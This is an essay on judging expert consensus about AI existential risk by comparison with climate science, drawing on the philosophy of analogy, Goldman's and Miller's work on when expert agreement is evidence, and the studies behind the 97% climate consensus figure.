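# Judging expert consensus on a risk by comparison with another field

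## How a risk is judged by comparison with another field

Most people who form a view on a technical risk cannot check the evidence themselves, so they look to experts. When the experts disagree, or nobody is sure who the experts are, people often compare them with experts in another field whose standing few dispute, usually climate science. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some argue that warnings about AI deserve the same hearing as warnings about the climate, while others argue that AI researchers agree far less than climate scientists do. People also make comparisons with aircraft engineers, cancer doctors and the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

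An online exchange from 2022 gives a simple example of this reasoning. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reported interviews with 22 members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. All of them either doubted that general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction or thought that the movement gave AI safety too much attention. Trötzmüller wanted better material for such doubters and suggested modeling it on Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science.

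Readers of *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* discussed the suggestion in the comments on the EA Forum. One doubted the model, noting that scientists essentially agree that humans are causing climate change and asking whether experts agree as strongly on the existential risks of AI. Another answered that they do not, and that AI risk "just isn't a field of study in the same way", so it was unclear who the experts should be. This commenter thought technical AI researchers were perhaps the best choice but still not a good one, because their job is to work on particular problems, not to forecast where the whole field is heading and what will follow. The next reply agreed, and argued that a campaign to educate sceptics suits a mature field with high consensus, while a young field without consensus gains more from engaging with them. The comparison with climate science therefore affected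 whether to treat sceptics as people who had missed the answers or as parties to an open question.

In such an argument, the *source field* is the basis for comparison, usually a field whose expert consensus people already accept. Here it is climate science. The *target field* is the one whose contested risk claim is being judged, here research on existential risk from AI. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Expert consensus* is agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of relevant experts. The *consensus claim* is the exact claim they agree on, as distinct from similar claims on which they don't agree.

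The last of these definitions reveals a problem with the 2022 exchange. The reader compared a claim about the cause of current warming with a claim about whether a future technology could end humanity. A closer match for the AI claim would be that climate change will cause human extinction. Scientists can agree that humans are warming the planet without agreeing on that.

### The argument in premises

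Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Experts in the source field agree on a claim, *p*.
2. Their agreement is good reason to believe *p*, because the field has certain features.
3. Experts in the target field agree, or fail to agree, on a claim, *q*.
4. The target field has, or lacks, the same features.

Therefore the opinion of the target field's experts on *q* deserves like weight, or less weight.

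The conclusion is about how much weight an opinion deserves, not whether *q* is true, and a claim can be true long before experts agree on it. According to a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, probably about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. An observer in 1900 who inferred from the lack of consensus that carbon dioxide was harmless would have been wrong.

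The two versions of the conclusion also require different forms of premise 2. To argue for like weight, one must show that the features are *sufficient* to make agreement trustworthy, whereas to argue for less weight, one must show that they are *necessary*, or at least that the target field has no substitute for them. For example, climate scientists can compare their models with long temperature records. A field without such records might still run controlled experiments, so the missing records alone would not show that its experts deserve less trust.

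People often treat premise 2 as too obvious to state. In the 2022 exchange, it came up only in the third comment, which noted that scientists can model the climate and asteroid impacts mathematically, with high historical accuracy, and that consensus comes more easily in those fields. That explains why experts find it easier to agree, which is not quite the same as why anyone should believe them, though accurate models plausibly help with both.

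The familiar comparisons depend on different premises of the argument. The complaint that AI researchers agree less than climate scientists depends on premise 3, a factual claim about what AI researchers think, and requires a survey about the right *q*. The saying that nobody would board a plane whose engineers feared a crash depends mostly on premise 4, because it assumes that AI researchers can foresee their systems' failures as aircraft engineers can. Comparisons with asteroid impacts also depend on premise 4, since they require the target field to have models as good as those of orbital mechanics. Anyone who calls doubters "deniers" relies on premise 3, by assuming that experts in the target field agree on the claim the doubters reject.

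Even premise 1 can be doubtful. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI research with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to the supplement, roughly 100 of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. That figure is a supposition, not a poll result. Of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. The two claims also differ in kind. The claim about thermonuclear war concerns weapons that work as designed, whereas the AI researchers disagree about whether a machine would behave as its makers intend.

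### Borrowing trust, withholding it, and discrediting opponents

Comparisons of this form serve different purposes, one of which is to win trust for the target field. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) observes that on cancer people listen to doctors trained to treat it and feel free to ignore business executives and lawyers. On AI safety, he complains, they listen to psychologists and web developers. The comparison asks readers to defer to AI safety researchers as they do to oncologists. But oncologists have treated many patients and seen which treatments failed, while nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system succeed or fail. Both groups are trained in their subject, but it is unclear whether that training is why people trust oncologists.

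A comparison with another field can also be used to argue that consensus is achievable. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should try to build agreement among AI researchers. It answers the objection that they are too divided by saying that climate scientists "also vehemently disagreed" but reached consensus through sustained effort in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The comparison supports the modest claim that deep disagreement does not rule out later consensus, but it gives AI researchers no extra authority today, and it rests on a single case in which the effort succeeded.

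Others use such comparisons to argue against trusting the experts. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, a student essay posted on the EA Forum, compares three groups who foresee catastrophe: climate scientists, AI researchers and some evangelical Christians. It concludes that AI researchers resemble the evangelicals more than the climate scientists. Unlike many such arguments, the essay explains what makes climate scientists credible, which is a record of predictions that came true. It cites an assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate. AI research, on the other hand, has a history of unfulfilled promises, for which the essay cites a British report of 1973 and a Japanese project that ended in 1992.

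It is reasonable to ask about a field's record of prediction, but the failures in the essay are cases where researchers promised capable machines too early. They are good reason to doubt an early date for advanced AI, and much weaker evidence about what such a machine would do if somebody built it. Both examples are also more than thirty years old. The essay also likens AI forecasts to religious prophecy, which adds little unless prophecies fail because they are religious.

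The last use of the comparison is to discredit opponents. Yampolskiy defines "AI risk denial" as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He says he adapted the wording from definitions of other kinds of science denial, and he cites an encyclopedia article on climate change denial. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, likewise warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, just as scepticism about climate science delayed policy ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe). But the survey's stated aim is to explain a "massive divergence" among experts, and if they disagree that much, there is no consensus for a sceptic to deny. Yampolskiy's evidence of a consensus is open letters with thousands of signatories. As he describes it, though, the signatories agree that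 it is important to devote resources to making AI safe, and someone can support that and still think an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

### Comparing hazards and comparing arguments

Some comparisons between AI and climate change are about the hazards themselves rather than the experts. Yampolskiy likens climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which AI grows from human level to superintelligence over years; a "hard takeoff", he writes, would be like global temperature rising 100 degrees in a week. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) and about 0.1% for climate change. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, says that climate change can be measured with thermometers, satellites and ice cores, while AI misalignment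 has a more uncertain probability, a contested mechanism and a worse worst case.

None of these statements settles whose opinion to trust. A hazard may be faster or larger than climate change even if the people who study it are poor judges of it. Measurability is the one property that is also relevant to how much to trust the experts, because they can find out that they were wrong about a hazard that instruments can measure. Climate scientists can be checked in this way. The size of the worst case is a reason to look harder at a risk, but not a reason to think that those who warn of it are better informed.

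Other comparisons concern the structure of an argument. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that people should fear AI for what it is now, not for what it might become. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He took Acemoglu to be arguing that because AI does harm today, nobody needs to worry about superintelligent AI later, and he applied the same reasoning to climate change to show the flaw. In his climate version, climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about the mass famine that some people say it could cause by 2100. In his economic version, the Dow Jones share index has fallen 0.5%, so warnings of a future collapse can be dismissed.

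These parallels with climate science are counterexamples to patterns of reasoning. If a pattern leads from true premises to an absurd conclusion about the climate, it is unsound and cannot support a conclusion about AI either. Accepting this does not require trusting AI researchers as one trusts climatologists.

Eugene Norman, whose comment Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, thought climate change was a bad analogy for AI. He argued that future climate change is a further stage of what is already happening, whereas nothing guarantees that today's narrow AI will lead to superintelligence. He was sure it would not, because algorithms do not become self-aware. Alexander replied that self-awareness was irrelevant and that learning systems were gradually becoming more general. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for instance, had learned to play Go,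 chess and shogi at the highest level.

Norman's objection has more force than it first seems to. A counterexample needs to share only the form of an argument, not its subject, but the climate version doesn't fully share the form of Acemoglu's argument. Acemoglu had also written that almost all progress in AI so far had little to do with artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. With that premise included, present harm is no longer his only reason for setting the future danger aside. The climate version has no matching premise, because nobody thinks that present warming has little to do with future warming. The remaining disagreement is about whether narrow systems lead to general ones, which has to be settled with evidence about AI.

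Another reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed a closer analogue, the argument that we should worry about the present effects of climate change *instead of* its long-term risks. This argument is about where to direct attention and does not imply that the long-term risks are unreal. Alexander considered a version of this reading in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* If public interest in AI is limited, someone who thinks the near-term risks are larger might reasonably want to shift it towards them. Alexander granted that this could make sense, then compared it with further parallel arguments to see whether people accept such trade-offs elsewhere.

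### What a good analogy requires

The terms *source* and *target* come from philosophers' work on analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, gives the basic pattern: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the *positive analogy* and the known differences the *negative analogy*. Mary Hesse adopted these terms in the 1960s and set the two domains side by side in a table. Rows show similarities between the domains, and columns show how the features of a single domain are connected, as when one feature causes another.

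For Hesse, the relations within each field matter as much as the similarities between the fields. She required some observable similarity, but also that the relations within the source be causal and that the known differences not involve any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. Physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, so when they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by her standard, however many similarities remained.

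Bartha thinks her conditions are broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but his argument was still reasonable. Bartha therefore requires two things. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, *within the source*, to the result being inferred for the target; the connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to block it.

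Counting similarities is a poor way to judge a comparison, because some similarities weaken the argument. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. By a count of similarities, Antarctica supports life on Mars now better than life on ancient Mars, because present-day Mars is also freezing. But cold is bad for life, and the microbes survive in spite of it, so the argument is stronger for the warmer, ancient Mars.

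Comparisons between fields of expertise invite the same mistake. Climate science and AI research both have university departments, doctoral degrees, conferences, heavy mathematics and large computers. Listing more similarities would not help much, because experts in fields with most of these features have also been collectively wrong. Premise 2 has to supply what Bartha calls the prior association, which here is whatever makes agreement among climate scientists a guide to the truth. Premise 4 then has to show that the target field shares it. The same requirement applies to arguments for withholding trust. A difference, such as AI research being younger than climate science or its hazard being man-made by a different route, counts only if the credibility of climate scientists depends on it.

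The 2022 commenter came close to meeting this standard. Climate scientists study the process their consensus describes, whereas AI researchers, according to the commenter, mostly build systems and do not study where the technology as a whole is going. If direct study of the process is part of what makes the climate consensus credible, this difference is critical, and would remain so even if every AI researcher agreed.

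## When agreement among experts is evidence

Premise 2 assumes that certain features of the source field make its experts' agreement trustworthy. To identify those features, we have to ask how likely the experts would have been to agree even if they were wrong.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a consensus supports a claim. It is the probability that the consensus would form if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would form if the claim were false. In an invented field, experts would reach consensus with probability 0.9 if their claim were true and 0.05 if it were false, so the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. In a second invented field, consensus would also form with probability 0.9 if the claim were true, but with probability 0.6 if it were false, perhaps because everyone learned the claim from the same textbook. The ratio there is only 1.5.

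By Bayes' theorem, a person who learns of the consensus should multiply their prior odds on the claim by this ratio. Someone who thought each claim 10% likely starts from odds of 1 to 9. The first consensus raises the odds to 18 to 9, a probability of 67%, and the second raises them to 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14%. The probabilities can differ this much even if a pollster finds the same level of agreement in both fields.

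How readily a field reaches consensus doesn't matter much either. If cautious experts would agree with probability 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.01 if it were false, the ratio is 20, which makes their consensus slightly stronger evidence than the first field's.

An outsider has to estimate these probabilities from what they can learn about the experts and how they came to agree. Philosophers have tried to work out what to look for.

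### Goldman's novice and the rival experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. A fellow scientist could check the experts' claims against her own knowledge, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to use. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can ask whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can assess intellectual experts in a similar way. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reason to think they are good.

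He lists five possible sources of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including the appraisals behind degrees and other credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Experts' arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because he cannot tell whether much of what they say is true. Goldman calls such claims *esoteric*. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing, the novice can notice this, and Goldman counts it as some sign of superior expertise. Goldman is warier of speed and polish, which a well-coached witness can also have. In a later work also called *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann doubts that performance in debate has any substantial weight, because a quack may do as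 well as a real expert or better.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. This doesn't prove that the sponsors biased the results, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, a reader learns little from the absence of an unfavourable conclusion in a company-sponsored report, because so few of these reports reach one. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating evidence to attract funding. A novice would then find that the other experts agree and take this as confirmation.

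Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, although a novice who can't judge answers in a field would seem unable to count how many an expert got right. His solution is that a statement only specialists can assess at one time may be open to everyone later. For example, only specialists can now assess a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to check it. People who keep getting such things right must know something that others do not. Once the novice has verified a few experts in this way, he has some reason to trust those they trained and those they vouch for.

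Grundmann points out that this seldom works. Historians, mathematicians and philosophers do not make predictions of this kind, and many predictions in other sciences come true only in laboratories, where laypeople cannot follow the results. He therefore relies mainly on agreement, but to count the experts on each side, one must already know who they are. He suggests treating membership of the scientific community as a mark of minimal expertise, since science normally selects for training and rewards critical thinking. Laypeople should withdraw this trust when they learn that the selection has gone wrong, as it did in Nazi race theory. A milder failure would be a selection effect in which a field attracts mostly people who already believe its main claim.

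### Why a copied opinion adds nothing

Goldman's best-known argument, about the second item on his list, is that an additional expert on one side doesn't always add weight to that side. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more about whether his claims are true by interviewing a thousand followers. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't help if all four merely passed it on.

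The reason becomes clear from the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim, and suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe it. The ratio for their joint agreement is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The factor is also 1 if Y adopts X's view only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

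Y can meet this condition without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Y can also meet it by listening to X's reasons, looking for flaws that X never considered, and agreeing only if the reasons hold up. Anything that would make the experts agree when they are wrong weakens this independence. Their opinions can still be correlated, since two good experts who have never met will often agree simply because both are often right.

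Even in a small group, the strength of agreement as evidence depends heavily on whether the experts reached their views independently. Suppose that ten experts accept a claim and that each, taken alone, is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If they form three independent groups whose members copy one another, there are only three independent opinions, and the combined ratio is 8. If they all copy one expert, it is 2. A survey would find unanimous agreement in all three cases, but someone who began by thinking the claim 1% likely should end at about 91% in the first case, 7% in the second and 2% in the third.

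Real fields usually fall between these cases. Suppose one of the ten did the original work and the other nine each checked it, endorsing it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Each endorsement then contributes a factor of 1.5. If the nine worked separately, the total factor is 2 times 1.5 to the ninth power, or about 77, and the person who began at 1% should now be at 44%. Checks can therefore be useful evidence even if each checker would miss six errors in ten and none repeats the original work.

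Goldman concludes that a novice can't simply side with the larger group, because a smaller one may deserve more trust if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. He says he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if creationists were more numerous, because he assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a novice who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may presume they are independent. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party. Goldman's objection seems right, and it means that anyone who relies on a headcount needs some evidence of independence.

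### Coady's objection

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, calls Goldman's claim the "non-independence principle" and argues that it is not true in general. In his view, the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. He agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but gives a qualified defence of it. Grundmann mentions such objections and sets them aside as technical.

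Dependent opinions can add evidence in one ordinary situation, when the followers are good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose that half of all authorities are good and are right nine times in ten, while the other half do no better than a coin toss. A novice who can't tell the two kinds apart hears one of them assert a claim, H. Averaged over both kinds, the authority would assert H with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, so the assertion is about 2.3 times as likely if H is true. Suppose also that a follower knows nothing about H but can judge competence. She follows a good authority with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.2, and repeats whatever the authority she follows says. Her agreement raises the ratio to about 4.6. A second follower with the same ability, who chooses separately, raises it to about 7.1.

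This case refutes the claim that people who defer add no evidence, but it is consistent with Goldman's formula. The follower is more likely to agree with the authority when H is true than when it is false, because good authorities are right more often and she tends to pick good ones. She therefore meets Goldman's condition without ever thinking about H.

The example also shows how little such followers can add. They are evidence about the authority, so however many there are, the ratio can never exceed 9, its value for someone who already knew the authority was good. A second good authority who had investigated H independently would raise it to 81. Coady is right that dependence doesn't always cancel the weight of numbers, but it does limit that weight, and the limit is low when the leaders have weak evidence.

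Even this limited weight depends on the followers choosing separately. Coady uses the economics of *information cascades* to explain what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people decided. Once the first few agree, it can be reasonable for the next person to go along with them even if her own evidence supports the opposite decision. From then on, we learn almost nothing about anyone's evidence from further agreement.

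Yampolskiy offered open letters as evidence of a consensus on AI risk, but we can't tell from the number of signatures whether the signers reached their views independently. People who sign late can usually see who signed early. If the famous names at the top persuaded them, the thousandth signature adds much less evidence than the first. It adds more if the later signers had each already thought the matter through and were waiting for a letter to sign.

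### Miller on what explains a consensus

Goldman builds his argument from pairs of individuals. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), thinks this overlooks how scientists work together. Scientists who argue with one another often reach a sounder conclusion than any of them would have alone, and members of large teams divide up a problem and rely on one another's results. By Goldman's standard, this interdependence should make their agreement weaker evidence.

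Part of this complaint is unfair to Goldman, who accepts that an expert's agreement adds weight if the expert has critically examined a colleague's reasons. The division of labour is a harder case for him. A specialist may accept a colleague's measurements without checking them, and a conclusion that combines many such contributions may still be very well supported. In such cases, the independence of the pieces of evidence matters, rather than the independence of the experts.

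Miller proposes treating a consensus as something that needs explaining. If there are squeaks in the kitchen, tooth marks in the cheese and a small hole under the cupboard, the best explanation is a mouse. In the same way, when shared knowledge is the best explanation of why experts agree, an outsider may infer that they are probably right. Shared knowledge has to explain the agreement better than three alternatives. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped watch. They may have suffered what Miller calls *epistemic misfortune*, in which misleading evidence or a common prejudice keeps leading them to the wrong answer. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true, which he calls a *non-cognitive consensus*.

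His example of a non-cognitive consensus, taken from the historian and philosopher John Beatty, is a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed seriously about how much radiation was safe. They feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists appeared divided, and thought the public would cope badly with scientific uncertainty. They would have had these reasons to appear united whatever the effects of radiation were, so the report's unity was poor evidence about those effects. Efforts to build a consensus for use in policy, such as the one proposed for the NeurIPS conference, carry the same risk, because participants may agree out of a wish to speak with one voice.

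Misfortune and non-cognitive motives both raise the probability that experts would agree on a claim if it were false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Miller sets three conditions for ruling out these alternative explanations for agreement.

**Shared standards.** The experts must mean the same thing by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence, a condition Miller calls *social calibration*. A consensus document from the 1994 United Nations conference on population and development in Cairo appears to fail it. According to a study Miller cites, the parties could all accept the document partly because expressions such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" remained open to different readings. Experts can meet the condition and still disagree about some things. Physicists dispute what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics,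 and Miller limits their consensus to the observable results it predicts.

**Different kinds of evidence agree.** If different types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, the pattern is probably real and not a product of how one type works. A consensus among a hundred laboratories that all used the same type would not meet this condition, however careful they were. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience, meaning that the available evidence seems to support one conclusion and the experts have not ignored or suppressed evidence against it. He argues that demanding more would be unrealistic because scientists have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence. Even in medicine, where rankings place randomised trials above observational studies, the same evidence is rated differently under different versions of the ranking.

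The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed that a consensus indicates knowledge if nobody coerced it, the group is large, and its members are so mixed that no common interest or bias could explain their agreement. The consensus among Soviet biologists who endorsed Trofim Lysenko's theories under threat of the Gulag fails this test because it was coerced. Miller objects that even in such a mixed group, different biases can lead different people to the same mistake, and gives the history of stomach ulcers as an example.

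For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 a prominent researcher had seemingly refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to promote the bacterial theory, since it meant that a single course of antibiotics would replace the antacids that patients took continuously. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to show that the consensus was wrong, and in 2005 he and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize. Miller acknowledges that there are other explanations for why the acid theory lasted so long, including that the bacterial theory was not very coherent until the mid-1980s. If so, the consensus, though wrong, was more reasonable than Miller's account suggests.

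Miller adds that Tucker counts only complete agreement as consensus, which makes it look very unlikely that bias could produce one. Suppose each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, for whatever reason. The chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. In most real cases of consensus, a large majority agrees and a few dissent, and mixed biases can produce that much more easily than complete agreement.

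**Social diversity.** Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no significant correlation, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less carcinogenic in open air, and all the lines of evidence agree. Tobacco companies then turn out to have supported every study. Knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the consensus, even though the studies themselves have not changed. In the terms used above, a reader who had put the chance of such agreement on a false claim at 0.05 might now put it at 0.6, which would lower the ratio from 18 to 1.5.

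Miller argues that the experts should differ in background as well as funding, because outsiders can't foresee every bias. He compares this to the way a randomised trial controls for factors that nobody has thought of. One of his historical examples is biologists who pictured the egg as passive in fertilisation and so overlooked its active part. The smoking case strongly supports diversity in whatever could plausibly distort the result, but it is much weaker evidence that every kind of diversity matters in every field. Miller treats all three conditions as matters of degree.

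### Critics and later work

In a later survey of the debate, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports several replies to his account. Jacob Stegenga thinks a consensus can be assessed without looking at who takes part, by checking whether the experts considered all the available evidence, judged it by several relevant criteria, and used methods strict enough to limit personal interpretation. He grants that diverse groups tend to do better on the first two, but thinks too much diversity makes the third harder. The disagreement is partly practical, because Stegenga's criteria would suit someone who can inspect the experts' procedures, whereas a layperson will usually find it easier to learn who paid for the research.

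A second critic, Luca Gasparri, distinguishes signs that a consensus is credible from conditions that lead a community towards the truth. He thinks Miller and Tucker identify the signs but don't explain how experts rationally combine their beliefs and come to trust one another. Miriam Solomon is more sceptical about consensus in general. She argues that scientists should divide their efforts among theories in proportion to each theory's empirical success, so consensus is justified only in the rare case where one theory has all of it.

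Miller criticizes accounts that look only at the evidence. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that the consensus on human-caused climate change is trustworthy because the theory has features of a good theory, such as successful predictions. Miller replies that by this reasoning the theory would be just as credible if only a minority of scientists accepted it, so the consensus would add nothing. This is a fair point about laypeople, who look to the consensus because they can't assess the theory.

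It also creates some difficulty for Miller's second condition, because someone able to judge whether the lines of evidence really agree hardly needs to be told that the experts do. The condition is still usable because Miller requires only that the lines of evidence appear to agree. A layperson who can't evaluate the evidence can still find out that there are several kinds, that separate groups collected them, and that no large body of contrary results is known.

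In 2016 Miller warned that scientific and non-scientific pressures can together produce a consensus too early, and that courts and policymakers may then defer to it when they should not. In a short book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), he returns to the question of how to tell in practice whether a scientific consensus amounts to shared knowledge, and asks how to deal with dissent. His account does not imply that a claim is false because the consensus on it fails his conditions. The experts may still have excellent reasons for the claim, but an outsider can't infer this from their agreement.

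### Matching explanations, not percentages

These accounts differ, but they all imply that anyone who uses trust in a source field to justify trust in another must show that the two agreements have similar explanations. Similar percentages of agreement are not enough and can even mislead. In the earlier example, each supporting expert had a likelihood ratio of 2. If a dissenting expert counts equally strongly against the claim, and ten independent experts split six to four in favour, the four dissenters cancel four of the supporters and the remaining two give a ratio of 4. Ten unanimous experts who all copied one colleague give a ratio of only 2. The divided field therefore provides better evidence, even though a survey would show more agreement in the unanimous one.

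The comparison holds only if something made agreement on a false claim unlikely in both fields. If rival groups with separate data tried and failed to overturn the claim in the source field, the target field needs its own rival groups or something else that would have exposed a shared mistake. The explanations for agreement do not have to match in every detail, since experiments can substitute for long records.

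The same test applies to arguments for giving a field less weight. A critic who claims that agreement in the target field deserves less trust has to show that something other than knowledge explains it better, such as shared training, a shared funder or deference to a few famous names. The critic also has to check that the same explanation does not fit the source field equally well. Showing that experts in the target field agree less often is not enough, because it only compares how often experts agree and does not explain why they do.

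## What climate scientists agree on, and how the agreement formed

Climate scientists agree that the planet is warming and that human activity is the main cause. This agreement is about warming that has already happened, not about how much harm further warming will do. According to the IPCC's 2021 report, the Earth's surface was about 1.06°C warmer in 2010–2019 than in the late nineteenth century. The IPCC's best estimate is that humans caused practically all of this warming, contributing 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

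People usually express the agreement as 97%. Two well-known studies reached that figure by different methods, and neither measured exactly how many scientists think humans are the main cause of global warming.

### Counting papers and asking scientists

In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known count of how many papers accepted that humans are changing the climate. Official statements by the IPCC and scientific societies all supported this conclusion, but she thought they might have played down legitimate dissent. To test this, she examined the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 and judged that 75% accepted the consensus, explicitly or by implication. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. None of the 928 papers rejected the consensus. She had found them by searching for "global climate change", but her article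 originally gave the search term as "climate change", which would have found far more papers. Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) corrected the error.

Her 75% depends on a generous reading, because she counted papers about the impacts of climate change, or about ways to limit it, as accepting the human cause. Another team later rated 894 papers from the same search and period by stricter rules and found that only 28% of the abstracts endorsed the human cause. That team also found no rejections, so her finding of no dissent is better supported than her 75%.

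In a survey published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to fill in a two-minute online questionnaire, and 3,146 did. Of the respondents, 82% said human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. Agreement was lowest, at 47%, among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits. It was highest, at 97.4% (75 of 77), among those who gave climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change.

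With so few specialists, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 91% to nearly 100%. The question was also weaker than the consensus claim, because someone who attributed only a third of the warming to humans could have answered yes. The economic geologists have since moved closer to the specialists. According to Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists*, 84.1% of them agreed in a 2019 survey.

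The more famous 97% comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013). The raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science, the website that Trötzmüller later suggested as a model for answering AI sceptics. They classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 without seeing the authors' names, and at least two people were meant to rate each one. Of these abstracts, 66.4% took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed a human cause, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% expressed uncertainty. The 97% is the share of endorsements among the 4,014 abstracts that took a position.

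Leaving out abstracts that took no position is reasonable, because scientists seldom restate what their colleagues already accept. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text, and received ratings for 2,142 papers. Among papers with no position in the abstract, authors rated more than half as endorsing a human cause. Of the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed a human cause. However, only 14% of the authors replied, and those who did may not have been typical.

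The standard for endorsement was fairly low. Of the 3,896 endorsing abstracts, only 64 explicitly named humans as the primary cause of warming. Another 922 stated that humans were causing warming without saying how much, and 2,910 only implied it, for example by treating carbon storage in soil as a way to limit climate change. Surveys about the main cause tend to find somewhat less agreement. In a 2012 survey, 89% of 623 scientists with more than ten climate papers attributed over half of the warming since the mid-twentieth century to human greenhouse gases. That is still a large majority, but the exact percentage depends on the strength of the claim.

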